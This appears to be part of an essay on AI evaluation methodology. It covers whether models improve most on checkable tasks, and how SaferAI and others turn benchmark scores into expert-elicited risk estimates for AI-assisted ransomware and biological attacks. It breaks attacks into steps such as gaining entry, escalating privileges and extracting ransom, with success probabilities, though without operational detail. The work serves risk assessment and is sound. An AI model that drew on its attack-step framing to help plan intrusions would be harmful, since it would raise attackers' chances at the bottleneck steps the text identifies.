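Ease of checking has a stronger causal explanation. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly, so models should improve most on checkable tasks, whatever the subject. The maintainers' study supports this explanation because the subject and even the code stayed the same while the standard for judging the code changed. METR's finding that models do poorly on philosophical arguments, a subject unrelated to software, also supports it.

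Neither result is conclusive. A maintainer's standard is harder to automate than a set of tests, but it is also stricter, so lower scores were almost inevitable. Models may also grade philosophical arguments badly for some other reason. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems with automatic scores, is a possible counterexample. Epoch found no acceleration on it, though it had too little early data to be sure. One possible reason is that recent training has not concentrated on work without external tools. Developers' choice of training tasks may therefore matter as much as whether a computer can check the work.

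Models are also improving on both kinds of task. If the models that write the best checkable code are also the best at designing evaluations, hard-to-check work would, like computer use, need its own threshold but not its own ranking of models. To find out, researchers would have to fill in the whole table for many models, remove the effect of general ability from the scores, and then apply Campbell and Fiske's check. Several people should judge the hard-to-check work independently, since a single judge's preferences could make unrelated tasks look like one ability.

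Current evidence better supports separating checkable from uncheckable work than separating coding from running experiments, because few published tests measure experiments alone. Choosing what to study deserves its own score either way, since it is a distinct activity and among the hardest to check. But ease of checking is a poor basis for naming categories, because it can change. If a company writes better tests, or trains a model to grade research proposals reliably, tasks move from the right-hand column to the left, and models may then improve at them quickly. Evaluators could instead name the categories after activities and report who or what judged the result for each score.

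## Using expert judgement to turn scores into risk estimates

Nobody can observe how often attackers would succeed with an unreleased model, but its developer can ask experts to estimate this. They divide a harmful activity into steps, judge how much a model with a given test score would raise the chance of success at each step, and combine these judgements. Synthetic validation also builds an estimate for a whole job from its parts, but it uses measured correlations, while expert estimates rely mostly on opinion.

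### Why the weakest step matters most

Suppose an attack has four steps. The attacker's chances of completing them, each assuming success at the steps before it, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The chance of completing the whole attack is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.072

If AI help raises the third chance from 0.2 to 0.4, the total doubles to 0.144. If it makes the first step certain, the total rises only to 0.08, a gain of one ninth. Improving a single step can multiply the total by at most 1 divided by that step's present chance:

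| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Largest possible multiplier | 1.11 | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |

This is the argument for drawing categories around bottlenecks. Suppose one model raises the attacker's chance of success at steps 1 and 2 to 1, while another raises only the chance at step 3, to 0.5. Both models average 0.675 over the four steps, but the attacker's chance of completing the attack is 0.10 with the first model and 0.18 with the second. A category of step 3 tests would distinguish the two models.

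Such a category can go out of date. Once step 3 reaches 0.8, perfecting it would raise the total by at most 25%, while perfecting step 4 would double it.

### Dependent steps and new routes

The multiplication is exact only if each chance assumes success at the earlier steps. Separate tests of each step usually give averages over everyone who tried, and these can mislead. In this version of the example, half the attackers are skilled, and the averages are the same as before:

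| | Skilled half | Unskilled half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Step 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 0.259 | 0 | 0.130 |

The true total is 0.130, not 0.072, because the people who get past step 3 are also good at step 4. Now suppose AI raises the average chance at step 3 to 0.4. If it does this by raising unskilled attackers to the skilled level at that step, the total rises by only a ninth, to 0.144, because most of these attackers then fail at step 4. If it helps only the skilled attackers, raising their chance from 0.4 to 0.8, the total doubles. An evaluator therefore needs to know whom the model helps as well as how much it helps on average.

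AI might also offer a way around the bottleneck. Suppose it suggests a second method for step 3 that works 30% of the time. If an attacker can try both methods and their results are independent, the chance of completing that step is 44% and the overall chance of success is 16%. If trying one method rules out the other, the attacker picks the better one and the overall chance is 11%. The risk has grown in both cases, but a test of the old method would show no change.

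### Estimating one step from a benchmark

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that applied expert judgement to one step of an attack. In this step, a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company must create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

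The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles from Cybench. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it used a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question.

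The experts estimated a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. They worked in two groups, and the second range doesn't show how much the groups disagreed. For the hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other both answered 38%. In a risk estimate that multiplies the probabilities of each step, the first group's answers would almost triple the risk and the second group's would raise it by half.

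The groups disagreed about what puzzles measure. The first group thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought that real malware work involves many connected problems, so solving isolated ones helps little. Better scores can't settle the disagreement, and Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles won't help. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies.

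Agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw one another's answers. For the fourth puzzle, one expert raised their answer from 40% to 55% after colleagues had given 55% and 60%. Averaging the two groups' answers doesn't resolve the disagreement between them, since the mean for the hardest puzzle, 58%, is at least 12 percentage points from every answer. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts can use tools other than probabilities to handle uncertainty. Here, they could calculate the risk twice, once for each group's view.

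### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In December 2025 Murray's organisation, SaferAI, extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattack. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The nine cyber scenarios range from an amateur who redirects invoices to a state unit that steals weapons designs.
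2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using incident reports and expert review.
4. Choose an indicator for each factor. The researchers considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and selected Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
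5. Ask experts for each factor's value at several levels of the indicator, with the lowest and highest values they find plausible.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a spread of possible totals.

The most fully described scenario involves gangs of about ten people who attack small firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Without AI, each technical step has a 50% to 90% chance of success, and multiplying these chances gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. If ten gangs made 200 attempts each and each success caused about $0.8 million of damage, the total would be about $102 million a year.

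The researchers used the two benchmarks for different factors:

| Indicator | Factors |
|---|---|
| BountyBench | Getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, number of gangs, attempts per gang |
| Cybench | Moving between machines, encrypting data, extracting payment, size of ransom, cost of recovery |

Some of these matches are poor, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They use Cybench's cryptography puzzles as a proxy for skill at ransom negotiation, reasoning that better encryption gives the gang more leverage. But extracting payment depends largely on persuasion, which Google and OpenAI put in a different category from cyberattack. Payment is also the step least likely to succeed, with a baseline chance of about 30%, so it limits the gang's income most. Whether firms pay has less effect on the harm, because recovery accounts for about 80% of the average loss, and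 firms that refuse to pay still have to recover.

To save effort, the researchers did not ask how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This is reasonable for any one step, since making it certain to succeed would raise the total by at most 18%. But this scenario has four such steps, and making them all certain to succeed would raise the total by about 70%.

### The estimates and their spread

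Nine experts each made about 50 judgements to estimate the factors for the small-firm scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists. The table shows the simulated specialists' results for the small-firm scenario. Each cell lists the most likely value, then the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
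|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang each year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of getting in | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 61% (10% to 92%) | 60% (23% to 90%) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Damage each year | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

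(The chance that an attack succeeds is not comparable with the 6.4% baseline, which is a simple product of best guesses.)

The uncertainty is far larger than the effect of better AI. For the AI of late 2025, the top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom, while moving to the stronger AI only doubles the most likely value. A regulator who set a limit of $1 billion a year could not tell from these figures whether the damage from either level of AI would exceed it. The comparison between the two levels may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, because an error in the baseline number of gangs, for example, would affect both levels. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the estimates can help to set priorities.

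The simulated specialists may also have been too cautious. Their estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. Over the whole chain, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. In two other scenarios, the simulated answers implied that late-2025 AI reduces the damage. This is poor evidence that AI hinders those attackers, because the researchers trace the result partly to answers with narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

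The human experts' risk estimates rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This could mean realistic tests are more informative. But the researchers had asked experts to use BountyBench scores to estimate the number of gangs and attempts, which have no upper limit, and the five tasks chosen from BountyBench may cover a wider range of difficulty. Asking experts to estimate the same factor with each benchmark in turn would separate these explanations.

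SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, also uses the human experts' answers to locate bottlenecks. It measures a step's difficulty as the negative logarithm of its chance of success. In the four-step example, step 3 accounts for 61% of the total difficulty. Without AI, gaining higher privileges was a greater obstacle than moving between machines, but with the AI of late 2025 it was a smaller one. If the experts are right, a developer that built its cyber category around gaining higher privileges would already need to revise that category.

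Murray and colleagues describe a study that instead identifies bottlenecks by resource use. It counts any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck, then measures how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. The two definitions can give different results, because a step can take many resources but be almost certain to work. Resource use may be the better guide where attackers can retry with few resources until they succeed.

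### Biological risk

Murray and colleagues also describe parallel work on biology by Luca Righetti (2025). Righetti starts from hypothetical results of uplift studies and benchmarks, such as a finding that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much more likely such a result would make an outcome such as an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

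If experts start from an uplift study, they do not have to infer practical success from performance on puzzles, which was the most disputed inference in the cyber pilot. The starting success rate still matters, because an increase of 10 percentage points triples a rate of 5% but raises a rate of 50% by only a fifth. The available trials are also imprecise. Active Site's laboratory trial has a wide margin of error, so an estimate of epidemic risk based on it would too.

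The baseline is also harder to set for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, where there are incidents to count. The rarity of biological attacks limits how high the baseline could be, but only loosely. If a particular kind of attack hadn't happened in fifty years, the 95% upper confidence bound on its yearly probability would still be almost 6%.

### Objections to the method

One objection is that a single hardest task can't represent a whole ability. A puzzle may take people a long time because it is tedious, or because it needs one obscure fact. Two of the five experts in the pilot gave a lower estimate for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one, and one of them explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity.

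Murray and colleagues responded by defining the question more tightly. The model experts are asked about must solve the named task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time, and mostly fail at harder ones. The researchers also encourage experts to consider what else such a model could do. This definition is clearer, but real models don't fit it. On BountyBench, the researchers ranked 47 tasks by difficulty, and the best agent of late 2025 had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To place it on their scale, they added these ranks to get 113, and found that the first 14 ranks add up to 105. They therefore treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, although it had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones.

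Benchmarks also run out of difficult tasks. The researchers chose two benchmarks that the models of late 2025 had not mastered, and asked experts about a future model that had mastered them. Every model beyond that point gets the same estimate, however capable it is. Models that can take over a hardened company network may well have reached that point already. SaferAI says it is adding other indicators, including simulated networks, records of what models did during tests, and incident data.

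A more basic objection is that experts might do better if asked for the total risk directly. Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's summary, argued that multiplying estimates for each step leaves out considerations that could change the answer completely. More criminals will attempt attacks if they become very profitable, and victims will spend more on defence if losses mount, but the risk models hold defences constant and treat the factors as independent.

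SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited three older studies in which splitting a question into parts improved the estimates. Experts asked for a total might also each imagine a different attack. Fabien answered that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI accepted that the static design is probably the main weakness for now, and hopes to collect and compare estimates of the steps and of the total.

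Fabien's argument is strong for estimating total damage but weaker for drawing categories, because a single total doesn't show which step holds attackers back. An evaluator could use the step estimates to decide what to test, and ask for the total separately.

### Comparing estimates with events

SaferAI had not yet checked its risk models against incident data when it published the summary. The researchers tested one reviewer by altering three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests the reviewer would notice large mistakes, but not that the original figures were right.

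The method produces predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One scenario implies that ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially once models master BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think security companies should see such a rise in their data. They also want to publish predictions before the results of uplift studies are out. Attack records are harder to use for testing predictions because models and attacks are changing at the same time.

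The simulated specialists did not expect attempts per attacker to be the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios, partly because more attempts bring more risk of arrest. British reports of faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks this autumn suggest that the number of attempts has grown more than the specialists expected. This comparison is rough, because the reports contain no count of attempts and don't match any one scenario.

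Active Site's trial is a cleaner test of expert judgement, though it did not test this method. Forecasters predicted that about five times as many novices with AI would complete the core laboratory sequence as actually did, a gap too large to be due to chance. If experts similarly overestimate attackers' chances of completing single steps, multiplying those estimates would compound the error.

Nuclear power provides a longer record. SaferAI's summary describes the first systematic estimate of reactor risk, which American regulators published in 1975 and partly disowned in 1979. Its probabilities were disputed, but the analysis found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with failures of this kind. In this single case, chosen by advocates of the method, the analysis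 was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk.
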